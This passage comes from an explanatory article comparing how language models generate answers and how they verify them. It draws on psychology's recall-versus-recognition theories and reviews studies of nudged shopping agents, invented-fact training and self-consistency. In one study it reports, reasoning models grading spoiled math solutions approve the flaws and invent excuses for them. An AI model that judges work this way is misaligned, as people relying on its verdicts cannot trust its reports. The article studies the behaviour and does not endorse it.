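| AddSub (arithmetic) | 80.8% | 82.5% | 89.9% |
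| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 77.2% | 90.7% | 94.4% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 83.8% | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Tracking coin flips | 93.4% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 72.8% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 68.2% | 67.6% | 60.9% |

The gains in arithmetic are striking because the training questions were about topics such as diets and job interviews. The System 1 advantage in common sense is weaker. Llama's System 1 versions beat the original by at most 1.4 points. The large gap on StrategyQA comes from a 6.7-point drop in the System 2 version, and that drop shrinks to 0.2 points with SimPO.

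The two versions also differed in length and certainty. The System 2 version wrote more when asked to turn its response into a final answer, even though the answers it was trained on were not longer than the System 1 version's. It assigned lower probabilities to its own tokens, and it used more hedging words such as "might" on arithmetic and common-sense questions. The System 1 version gave a definite answer more often, but only on the common-sense questions.

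Ziabari and colleagues took from psychology the expectation that intuition is confident and deliberation more alert to uncertainty, and their results broadly fit it. But imitation could produce the same result, because the deliberate answers in the training data contain hedges. The researchers found that definite answers were more common on only one kind of task, and only then proposed that context decides which style becomes active. They also trained seven versions on mixtures of the two styles, and accuracy changed gradually from one extreme to the other. Mixed training data should produce such a gradual change whether the model has one process or two.

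The System 1 version is also not "fast" in Hagendorff and colleagues' sense, because it learned from answers of about 80 tokens. "System 1" describes the content of the reasoning in this experiment, whereas in the earlier one it meant that the model wrote no reasoning at all.

### Shopping with reasoning on and off

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested the theory more directly in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, and stated their hypotheses in advance. Their agents were language models that operated a web browser. Each of the 3,600 agents visited a simulated grocery shop and chose between two products in each of six categories. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning turned off and half with it set to high.

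A third of the agents saw a neutral shop, a third saw one with a product already selected in each pair, and the rest saw one that presented a product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The last two shops used *nudges*, changes in presentation that steer a choice without restricting it. Researchers class a preselected option as an automatic nudge because accepting it takes no thought. They class information about other people's choices or opinions as a reflective nudge because it works only if someone takes it in. Halimeh and colleagues therefore predicted that reasoning would weaken the effect of preselection and strengthen the effect of the satisfaction claim.

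| Estimated chance of choosing the target product | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Both predictions were right on average. The two effects went in opposite directions, which also rules out that reasoning simply makes a model harder to influence. But a single process could also explain the results. A satisfaction rating provides some information about the product and preselection provides almost none, so an agent that makes more use of relevant information will follow the rating more and the preselection less.

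The averages also hide large differences between models. Reasoning cut acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48% in Gemini 3.5 Flash but made almost no difference in GPT-5.4-mini. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's response to the rating from 91% to 99% and slightly lowered GPT-5.4's, which was already near 100%. Halimeh and colleagues noticed afterwards that reasoning weakened the effect of preselection mainly in the larger models and strengthened the effect of the rating mainly in the smaller ones. They had not predicted this and treat it as tentative.

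To check whether the reasoning setting really turns reasoning on and off, they also asked the models to count letters in real and invented words. Accuracy rose from 80% with reasoning off to 99% with it on. But with the setting off, the models went through the word letter by letter in 59% of their visible answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 87% of its answers, and both scored 100% under either setting. GPT-5.4-mini almost never did it, and its accuracy rose from 33% to 96% when reasoning was on. For some models, turning reasoning off only moves the steps into the answer, so an experiment that uses the setting to compare fast and slow thinking may be comparing two cases of slow thinking.

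### Fast and slow, producing and judging

None of these experiments compared producing an answer with judging one. Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of task:

| | Producing an answer | Judging a given answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: no written steps | Replying "Paris" when asked for the capital of France | A one-token "yes" or "no" on whether Paris is the capital |
| Slow: many written steps | Writing a long proof | Checking a proof line by line before giving a verdict |

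One system can combine slow generation with fast verification. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes out a solution while a fast predictor scores the possible paths. On the bat-and-ball problem, the predictor, which should catch the mistake, may favour the fluent but wrong argument for 10 cents so strongly that the system never explores the correct path. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), by contrast, models invented new cognitive reflection problems, reflected on their attempts and tried again, so both generation and verification could be slow.

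Fast judging can also succeed on problems where the System 1 label would lead us to expect failure. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, tested Jev, a model built as a general "System One". It takes a list of options and returns a probability for each in a single call, with no reasoning text. They gave it Hagendorff and colleagues' 150 problems, each with four answer choices, including the tempting wrong one. Jev chose correctly 99% of the time. It also scored 96% on control versions in which the tempting answer is right, so it wasn't just avoiding tempting answers. People scored 38% on the original problems, but the comparison isn't fair because they had to produce their answers. Jev may also be working out the answer first and then finding it in the list, which would not be checking in the usual sense.

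Jev did much worse in games where two players choose an action at the same time and a table shows the payoffs. Yang and colleagues picked games in which the action with the best average payoff is the wrong reply to a rational opponent. Jev chose correctly in 33% of them, no better than chance with three actions. When told what the opponent would do, it scored 98%. In a separate call, Jev predicted the opponent's action correctly 90% of the time. When the researchers included that prediction in the next call, Jev scored 94%. This result is one of five predictions the paper derives from its account of Jev. The written prediction works like a one-line chain of thought, so extra steps can help a model choose among given options as well as produce an answer.

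Anyone measuring the generation-verification gap therefore has to give both tasks a similar chance to use written steps. Suppose that a model, after correction for guessing, has these invented scores:

| | Producing | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50 | 60 |
| Slow | 80 | 85 |

The gap depends more on whether answers and verdicts are produced at the same speed than on the difference between the tasks. It is 10 points when both are fast and 5 when both are slow, but comparing slow answers with fast verdicts gives −20, and comparing fast answers with slow verdicts gives 35.

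Comparing a model's fast and slow answers can help explain a gap between generating and verifying. If the gap shrinks when both tasks get more steps, part of it probably came from too little computation in a single pass, which favours the task asymmetry reading. If it doesn't shrink, it may have another cause, or the extra steps may not have been useful. An improvement from written steps doesn't show that the model has a verifier, since the steps may contain only calculation. It also isn't evidence for separate machinery, because every step runs through the same weights as the quick answer.

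## Recognising a fact before being able to state it

Psychologists distinguish *recall*, in which people produce something they learned earlier, from *recognition*, in which they see it and judge whether they learned it. This distinction is closer to the one between generating and verifying than the distinction between fast and slow thinking is. People usually do better at recognition, and the theories about why also apply, with some changes, to language models that judge facts better than they state them.

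### Recall as a search followed by a check

John Anderson and Gordon Bower proposed in 1972 that recalling a list of words takes two steps. A person searches long-term memory for candidates, then checks each one for signs that it was on the list. In a recognition test, the experimenter supplies the candidate and the person only has to check it, which on this account is why recognition is easier than recall.

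The check relies on memories of the occasion. *A propositional theory of recognition memory* (Anderson and Bower, 1974) gives the example of someone who studied the word "dog" while their stomach gurgled, and who thought of a dog chasing a cat. If "cat" was also on the list, remembering that thought is good evidence that "dog" was there too. Remembering only the gurgling is weaker evidence, so the person will be less confident. Anderson and Bower objected to the common assumption that recognition only measures how strong a memory is. They also report earlier experiments in which they made the search more successful and the check less successful at the same time, which suggests that the two steps are separate.

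If recall includes the check, people should recognise every word that they can recall. Endel Tulving had already reported exceptions in *When is recall higher than recognition?* (1968), and in 1973 he and Donald Thomson found many. Their participants studied pairs such as "train" and "black", then tried to pick out the second word of each pair from among other words, without seeing the first. They failed to recognise many of the words, but often recalled a missed word such as "black" when they later saw "train".

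Anderson and Bower replied that people attach the memory to a word's meaning, not to the word itself. "Black" suggests soot and engine smoke next to "train", but a colour next to "white". Someone who sees "black" in a different setting may think of the wrong meaning, and the check then finds nothing. Recognition therefore also requires retrieving the right meaning from the word, a step the 1972 theory had assumed would nearly always succeed.

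The revised theory can be tested, because it implies that people should rarely fail to recognise a word they can recall if it has only one meaning. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, asked 54 people to pick out famous surnames and then to recall the same surnames from cues. They had failed to recognise 53.4% of the names they later recalled. Muter (1984), in *Recognition and recall of words with a single meaning*, found the usual pattern for common surnames such as Cooper, but a failure rate of only 1.4% for names that belong to just one well-known person, such as Kierkegaard. The revised theory therefore did more than redescribe Tulving and Thomson's result. It also means that recognition isn't always easier than recall, since a good cue can help more than seeing the answer itself.

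### One kind of memory evidence or two

People recall common words better than rare ones but recognise rare words better than common ones, which *Bilingual Proficiency Effects on Word Recall and Recognition* calls the "word frequency paradox". According to *Recognition memory across the lifespan*, common words seem familiar even when they weren't on the studied list, so people wrongly accept them as having been on it. Rare words have fewer associations from other occasions, and studying them probably leaves a more distinctive memory.

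A theory with a search and a check can account for this because common words are easier to find and rare words are easier to check. A theory can't account for it if each word has a single strength that determines both results, because this is the kind of reversal that state-trace analysis is designed to detect.

A separate dispute concerns recognition alone. In an influential 2002 review, Andrew Yonelinas defended the view that recognition draws on two processes. *Familiarity* is a sense of having met something before, and *recollection* brings back details of the occasion. In the standard example, which *The effect of intrinsic image memorability on recollection and familiarity* credits to George Mandler, you see a man on a bus and are sure that you know him, but you can't say how. You recognise him through familiarity, and if you then remember that he is the butcher from the supermarket,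 that is recollection.

Much of the evidence comes from confidence ratings. Researchers plot the share of studied words that people accept as studied against the share of new words they accept, starting with only the most confident answers and then adding less confident ones. If studying added a similar amount to each word's strength, the curve would be symmetrical. *Attention, memory and consciousness* reports that the curves are usually lopsided. Yonelinas's explanation is that some studied words bring back a definite recollection, and people accept these with high confidence however familiar they seem.

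John Wixted and John Dunn have defended accounts in which recognition depends on a single memory strength. The curve also becomes lopsided if studied words vary more in strength than new words do, which is plausible because people pay more attention to some words than to others. Wixted allowed that there might be two kinds of memory evidence, but argued that people combine them into one strength before they decide. Evidence that a decision uses a single strength therefore doesn't rule out more than one source for it.

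The two camps also disagree about how to interpret people's reports that they "remember" a word or just "know" that it was on the list. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* explains that, in single-strength accounts, people answer "remember" when memory strength is above a high threshold and "know" when it falls between that threshold and a lower one. In one of the clearest results against this view, Gardiner and Java found in 1990 that real words drew more "remember" answers and invented words drew more "know" answers. *Revisiting the remember–know task* failed to replicate that result. But *Memory's double take* (2026) found that a model with both recollection and familiarity fitted short-term memory for visual items better than standard one-component models. *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory*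 concludes that the matter is difficult to settle from behaviour alone, because the competing models come in so many versions.

### Teaching language models invented facts

Researchers can control exactly how often a fact appears in a language model's training, provided that the fact is new to the model. Davidson and colleagues therefore made up 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One is that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact had ten paraphrased sentences, for a total of 1,500.

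Davidson and colleagues trained four families of open models, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, each at a smaller size of 3 to 4 billion weights and a larger one of 11 to 14 billion. The models saw only the sentences during training. In the tests, they had to name the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari or judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure. The researchers asked the verifying question both ways, "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", so that a model couldn't score well just by agreeing. The models had to write out some reasoning before both answers and verdicts, so that neither task had an advantage from written reasoning.

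The experiment had three phases:

- **Acquisition.** The models trained on the sentences over and over, with a test after every pass. In all eight models, verifying improved before generating did. The gap usually closed once both were good, though the smallest Phi-4 kept one throughout. Larger models learned faster.
- **Continual learning.** The models then trained on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts drawn from Wikipedia. They soon lost the ability to state the invented facts. Their verdicts got worse more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.
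- **Updating.** Starting again from models that had learned the facts, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every sentence with a new answer and continued training. The models switched to stating the new answer and practically stopped stating the old one. When asked to judge, they accepted both.

Davidson and colleagues call this last condition a "multi-verse" state. They don't find it surprising, because no sentence in the training data denies the original fact. Similarly, a news article about a new prime minister seldom adds that the old one no longer holds the job.

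The *training loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, did not reveal the gap. It could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed. During continual learning, the loss on the original sentences rose as the models lost the ability to state the facts, but it kept rising after the verdicts had levelled off.

The verifying test may have been easier than it sounds. According to the paper's appendix, the false claims paired an invented answer with something real, as in the claim that Hoibalbali cures malaria. Davidson and colleagues chose real diseases because it would be unclear whether an imaginary drug cures a different imaginary disease. But a model could reject the malaria claim using what it has learned about real malaria treatments, and accept the true claim because it has seen both invented names before. It would then pass without having learned which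 invented cure goes with which invented disease. Answering the generating question requires that knowledge, so part of the early lead for verifying could come from the choice of false claims.

Training on real material has produced a similar pattern and another reason for caution. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 44% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions it had to answer in its own words, but stayed at about 65% on multiple-choice questions outside medicine. When the researchers tested the same facts in both formats, the model again got worse at producing answers but hardly changed at choosing them.

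The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the medical training and incorrectly after it. In 77% of them, the answer was too wordy or in the wrong format for a grader that required an exact match. This is understandable, since the medical training had taught the model to explain its answers. When the researchers put four worked examples in the prompt, the model got 90% of the 300 right. Most of what looked like lost recall was therefore a change in how the model presented its answers.

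This problem is less likely to affect Davidson and colleagues' results, because their grader looked for the invented name anywhere in the model's answer, and a language model acting as a second grader gave similar scores. The ability to judge answers may not always survive later training. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, two Qwen models scored 13 and 16 points lower on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, after the same medical training.

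### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Nobody outside the companies knows what commercial models saw in training, so Davidson and colleagues compared topics that people write about more or less often. They asked models from OpenAI and Google about events between 2002 and 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which get a lot of coverage; NBA basketball scores, which get less; and winning lottery numbers, which get very little. The false versions were close to the truth, with index values off by up to 2%, basketball scores off by one to ten points, and two of the five lottery numbers wrong.

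The results follow the same order as the training experiments. For the least-covered events, the models could neither state the answer nor judge whether a given answer was right. For events with more coverage they could judge answers, and for events with still more they could do both. The models reached that last stage later for basketball scores than for share prices, and never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

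Davidson and colleagues use GPT 5.4's results for basketball games from around 2013 to work through an example. Alice and Bob disagree about a score from that period, and Alice is right. If they ask the model for the score, they have a 50% chance of hearing the right one. If they ask it to judge each claim separately, it accepts a right score 80% of the time and rejects a wrong one 88% of the time, so the chances are:

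| Verdict | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70% |
| Accepts only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 10% |
| Accepts neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 18% |

The multiplication assumes that the model's mistakes about the two claims are independent. If the model instead judged perfectly whenever it could state the score, all its mistakes would fall on the other half of the games. On those games it would have to accept 60% of right scores and reject 76% of wrong ones, an average of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Alice would then win 73% of disputes and Bob 5%.

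That 68% corresponds to the 9-point gap remaining after allowing for guessing, and it is the best sign in these data that a commercial model recognises facts it can't state. It isn't very secure, because each of the three measured rates has a margin of error of five to seven points. If all three were off by that much in the unfavourable direction, the 68% would fall to 50%.

Davidson and colleagues also looked for the multi-verse state in commercial models. They used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, and asked the models whether a given song held a given position in a given week. The false claims named either a random song from the top ten or the song that held the same position a few weeks earlier or later. For GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of rejecting a song from a nearby week were about 40% lower than for a random song, and the models most often accepted false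 claims that used songs from the weeks immediately before and after.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that old answers remain after a model is updated. A new chart doesn't make last week's chart false, so the models never had an old answer to discard. Gemini 3 Flash also confused songs from later weeks about as often as songs from earlier ones. The models may be mixing up similar dates, as people do.

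### Smaller models and more reasoning

Companies often make smaller models by *distillation*, which means training them to imitate a larger one. The smaller models' larger raw gaps mostly disappear after the correction for guessing, but two other effects of distillation don't depend on that correction. First, the smaller models knew few facts that the largest model in their family didn't. Only 7% of GPT 5.4 Mini's correct answers, and 6% of Gemini 3 Flash's, were to questions that the larger model had missed. Second, the smaller Gemini models, unlike the largest, tended to say yes.

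Asking for more reasoning did not close the raw gap. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning setting from low to medium, accuracy at producing answers changed by at most one point in each of the six models. The verdicts did change, as these averages over the three kinds of fact show.

| | Right answers accepted, low → medium | Wrong answers accepted, low → medium |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 82% → 90% | 36% → 39% |
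| GPT 5.4 Mini | 71% → 91% | 46% → 57% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 49% → 69% | 71% → 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% → 86% | 17% → 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% → 90% | 25% → 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78% → 63% | 44% → 37% |

The OpenAI models became more likely to accept anything, right or wrong, while Flash Lite became less likely to. Only the two larger Gemini models got better at both accepting what was right and rejecting what was wrong, and then only very slightly.

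Reasoning can help a model state a fact. Davidson and colleagues compared some reasoning with more reasoning, but two other groups found large gains when they compared reasoning with none. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall between a quarter and a third of them. In models built for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

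Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps with questions that need no working out. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 21% with reasoning off to 26% on one set of questions, and from 46% to 55% on another. Some of the benefit therefore comes from extra computation regardless of the text, while the rest depends on the content. The model's real reasoning tended to list candidate answers and related facts, and it recovered most of the gain when given a short list of those facts with reasoning turned off.

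Listing candidates and then settling on one looks much like Anderson and Bower's search and check, but empty text also helps, so this can't be the whole explanation. The gain from repeating "Let me think." levelled off and then shrank as the text got longer. If real reasoning behaves similarly, the low setting may already have given Davidson and colleagues' models most of the available help.

### One strength for each answer

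Davidson and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat generating and verifying facts as distinct capabilities. A simpler account, which they do not test, reproduces most of their results. In this account, a model has one strength for every possible answer to a question. It generates by stating the strongest answer and verifies by accepting any answer whose strength is above a fixed threshold. This account adds a rule for recall to the single-strength theory of recognition and is a version of the two readouts reading.

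The multi-verse state follows from this. Suppose the threshold is 2, and after an update the old answer has a strength of 3 and the new one has a strength of 4. The model outputs the new answer because it is stronger, but accepts both because both are above the threshold. The verifier is working correctly and has no separate copy of the old fact.

The other two phases depend on one more assumption, that a rival answer has a strength of 2.5 before training begins. For instance, a model might favour a familiar medicine whatever disease the question names. All these numbers are invented.

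| Point in training | Strength of the trained answer | Strongest rival | What the model states | Verdict on the trained answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 2.5 | The rival | Rejects it |
| Partway through | 2.2 | 2.5 | The rival | Accepts it |
| End of training | 4 | 2.5 | The trained answer | Accepts it |
| After unrelated training | 2.2 | 2.5 | The rival | Accepts it |

Verifying comes first because the trained answer's strength passes 2 before it passes 2.5. It also survives longer because, as unrelated training weakens the answer, its strength falls below 2.5 before it falls below 2. If the experimenter's false claims have a strength of about 1, the model rejects them throughout. The table doesn't explain why verdicts level off instead of continuing to decline, or why they level off at a higher score in larger models. Explaining this would require assuming that unrelated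 training stops weakening an answer at some point.

The order also depends on the threshold. If it were 3.5, the trained answer would beat its rival before the model accepted it, so generating would come first, and the model would reject the old answer after the update. The account therefore doesn't explain why verifying comes first. But if we set the threshold below the strongest rival to match the order of learning, the account does predict the order of forgetting, so these two findings of Davidson and colleagues are less independent than they look.

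The threshold explanation also fits the effect of the reasoning setting. Changing the threshold alters verdicts but not generated answers, and it makes a model accept both right and wrong answers more often, or both less often. This happened in all four models whose verdicts changed by more than a few points.

When people update models by other methods, the old answer sometimes remains the strongest. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), a 4-billion-weight Qwen model still gave the outdated answer to 9.8% of reworded questions on one benchmark after an ordinary update. A method designed to suppress old answers cut this to 1.3%. Both figures fit the idea that an old answer's strength can be reduced by degrees, but they also fit many other theories.

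A more demanding test would use the model's own mistakes. Partway through training, the model in the table states the rival, which has a strength of 2.5, and it should also accept the rival if asked. Davidson and colleagues made up the false answers they offered their models, so their main results don't show whether models accept their own mistakes. If they do, that might explain a result from Song and colleagues, who measured the gap by having a model filter its own answers and found none for factual questions with one Qwen model. Davidson and colleagues discuss this result in their appendix and suggest that the model had seen those facts often enough for the gap to close. On the single-strength account, filtering should do little for facts at any stage, since the model also accepts the answer it prefers to state.

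No threshold could explain a model that states the new answer but rejects it and accepts the old one, because if the old answer at 3 is above the threshold, the new one at 4 must be too. A change in training that made a model better at stating facts but worse at telling true statements from false ones would also be hard to explain, just as the word frequency paradox is in people.

One of Davidson and colleagues' results is hard to explain with a single threshold. GPT 5.4 Nano accepted 49% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones, so the wrong answers would have to be stronger than the right ones. The experimenters made the wrong answers by altering scores at random, which gives no reason to expect them to be stronger. Something other than the strength of the answer must have influenced the verdicts. The wording is a possible cause, because some of the questions asked whether a statement was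 *incorrect*, and a model that leans towards "False" would then appear to accept the statement.

An answer's strength must also depend on the question, as Tulving and Thomson's word pairs would suggest. Language models are often worse at questions that reverse the order in which they learned a fact. A model may correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. Calderon and colleagues found this pattern in 12 of their 13 models. GPT-5, for example, recalled 83% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder than the original, and for nine models it was easier.

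Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. But a link in one direction would be enough to explain the result. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, the model can recall where Oasis first played and compare that with the question. Verifying would then do better because the proposed answer is a useful cue, and both tasks would draw on the same stored facts.

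### How far the results extend

Davidson and colleagues tested only facts that take a single step to retrieve. Their training sentences were short and stated each fact outright, so real text probably teaches facts less efficiently. They also added the facts to models that had already finished their main training, so it is unclear whether the same order holds during that training. In the tests on commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes wrote that a lottery question was probably a test of whether it would make things up, which could have affected its verdicts.

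They attribute the gap to the choice of training data and methods rather than to a fundamental limit of transformers, the type of network behind these language models. Their reasons are that the gap closed with enough exposure and that the commercial models did well on facts with plenty of coverage. This explanation is convincing for the gap that appears while a model is learning a fact, but less so for the acceptance of outdated answers, since more sentences about the new answer would not necessarily weaken the old one. An obvious test would be to add sentences that explicitly deny the old answer and see whether the models stop accepting it.

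## When a model rejects its own answer

In the experiments on invented facts, Davidson and colleagues wrote the false answers that their models judged. Researchers can instead ask a model to judge its own answer. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), which reports this example, measured such disagreements systematically.

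### How often models agreed with themselves

*Generator-verifier consistency* is the share of questions on which a model's verdict matches its answer. If the model were only asked whether its own answer is right, it could get a perfect score by always saying yes. Li and colleagues avoided this with two designs in which guessing scores 50%. In three of their six tasks, they asked for both good and bad answers, and the model had to accept the good ones and reject the bad ones. In the other three, the model chose between two options in random order.

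| Task | What the model wrote | What it then judged | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A right and a wrong answer to a sum | Whether the answer is correct | 68% | 76% | 54% |
| Planned arithmetic | An equation with one number changed to reach, or miss, a target | Whether the equation holds | 66% | 62% | 50% |
| Harmful questions | A harmless or a harmful reply | Whether the reply is harmful | – | – | 52% |
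| Conflicting instructions | A text in the voice of an assigned character | Which of two characters wrote it | 80% | 52% | 49% |
| Trivia | A right and a misleading answer | Which one is right | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| Style | A rewrite that is, for example, funnier | Whether the original or the rewrite is funnier | 93% | 94% | 75% |

The scores are out of date, but a weakness in the method still matters. In one example from the paper, a model had to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment in the voice of a gun-control advocate. It wrote that the right to bear arms is critical. As the verifier, it then attributed the text to a supporter of the amendment. The method counts this as an inconsistency, even though the verdict was sensible and the mistake was in the writing.

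To reduce the disagreement, Li and colleagues had Alpaca-30B, an open model, write answers and judge them. They kept only the pairs in which the answer and the judgment agreed, trained the model on those, and used the trained model to produce data for the next round. Nobody had to label answers as right or wrong. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a single round of this kind as the most common way to train for consistency.

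After three rounds, average consistency had risen from 65% to 94%. Training on all the pairs, including the conflicting ones, left it at 63%. Consistency also improved on writing styles and question types that were not in the training data.

Accuracy did not always rise with consistency. On conflicting instructions, the share of good texts doubled from 42% to 84%, but on trivia the generator improved by only one point. In planned arithmetic, the generator's accuracy rose from 44% to 63% in the first round, then fell to 48% by the third, while consistency kept rising from 82% to 97%. Evidently, training can make a model's verdicts match its answers even when the answers are wrong. The training included both answers and verdicts, so we can't tell from it whether practice at one carries over to the other.

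In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran similar checks on ten newer models. In one check, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then tries to solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on this check, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the models had to give an example of a concept and then judge whether it was valid, they averaged 0.89.

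The two researchers also measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. This would make sense if a false belief led a model both to give a wrong answer and to approve it. But within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept. The pattern therefore appears only when comparing the ten models, which may also differ in how readily they approve whatever they are shown.

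### Models that write better than they judge

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued that models learn to produce expert-looking work without needing to understand it, whereas people nearly always need some understanding first. This is a comparison between models and people, not a claim that models are better at generating than at verifying. The paradox holds for a task if a person who produces as well as the model would judge clearly better than the model does. Suppose a person and a model both write acceptable answers 80% of the time, but the person picks the right answer from a list 95% of the time and the model 85%. This is a case of the paradox even though the model judges better than it produces.

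West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading, summaries, common sense and inference. The models wrote answers, which crowd workers marked as acceptable or not, and also had to pick the right answer from a list. On ten datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing and lost to them at picking, and on seven both did. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary, it was right every time when the other options were off-topic but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy fell much less.

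In a second experiment, the models answered questions about passages they had written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one. People answered questions about the models' passages more accurately than the models did. West and colleagues assumed that people would do even better on their own writing, but did not test this.

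The two scores in the first experiment are hard to compare. A written answer passes if it is acceptable, and there may be many acceptable answers, but a pick is correct only if it matches one particular option. Making the wrong options more subtle lowers the score for picking but can't affect the score for writing. West and colleagues also tested images, but Midjourney drew the pictures and other models judged them, so the results can't show how well one model does both. Models that do both can show the opposite failure. *GENIUS* (2026), a benchmark for image generation, found that models often understood what a request required but failed to draw it.

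Mathematics provides stronger evidence of poor judging. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took worked solutions with correct answers and spoiled the reasoning by removing a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting a step, or replacing the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models and 195 people then graded solutions from 0 to 3. A spoiled solution that got full marks counted as a miss.

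| | Solving the problem | Grading sound solutions | Grading solutions with a wrong answer | Grading spoiled solutions with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (on easier problems) | 81% | 83% | 80% | 75% |
| Nine models | at least 95% | at least 90% | at least 97% | 25% (o1) to 83% (Claude Fable 5) |

The models' written reasoning suggests why. They often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and then overlooked the flaw or made up an excuse for it. Sun and colleagues tested this explanation on four open models with activation patching. For spoiled solutions that a model had approved, they replaced the model's hidden states at the final answer with those from a copy of the solution in which the answer was one higher. This flipped the verdict in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

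This is good evidence that the models rely on the final answer when they grade the reasoning. It also counts against fully separate machinery for generating and verifying on this kind of question, because a verifier that starts by solving the problem is using the generator. The size of the gap is less certain. The solving score counted only final answers, so it didn't hold the models' own reasoning to the standard they had to apply as graders. Whether a missing step is a fault may also be a matter of taste, and people were close to chance at penalising it.

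### Ranking every candidate answer

Measuring consistency by yes-or-no agreement can also make an uncertain model look inconsistent. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% to three possible answers to a quiz question. Its best guess is the first answer, but if someone asks whether that answer is right, it should say no, because the same probabilities imply that the answer is probably wrong.

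In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the generator's and verifier's degrees of confidence for many candidate answers, instead of only the one the model chose. The generator's score was log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer's first token. The verifier's score was log(P("yes") / P("no")). They measured consistency as the correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if the scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

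This shows disagreements that the older method misses. The small model Gemma-2-2B agreed that a poodle is a mammal but was rather unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". Its most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

On questions about such categories, the correlation was 0.76 overall, but only 0.55 among the right answers and 0.45 among the wrong ones. The lower figures are more informative, because two scores will correlate across all answers whenever both tend to be higher for right ones, even if they have nothing else in common. On TriviaQA, where all the candidate answers were right, the correlation was 0.19.

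The training method, also called RankAlign, takes pairs of questions with candidate answers and trains the verifier to rank them in the same order as the generator. If the generator gives the first answer a clearly higher probability than the second, the loss is

−log σ(u₁ − u₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the log-probabilities of "yes" for the two answers, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as u₁ rises above u₂.

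RankAlign raised the correlation by about 32 points on average, and to 0.94 for categories, but it sometimes made performance much worse. On TriviaQA, the share of right answers that Gemma accepted fell from 64% to 40%. The generator's score for ranking the right answer highly, which is 100 if that answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second, fell from 53 to 10.

The poodle example suggests that the target itself may be wrong. A poodle is both a dog and a mammal, but most people would say "dog". If the verifier has to copy the generator's ranking, it learns to be less confident in "mammal" only because people say it less often.

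### Why a valid answer can be unlikely

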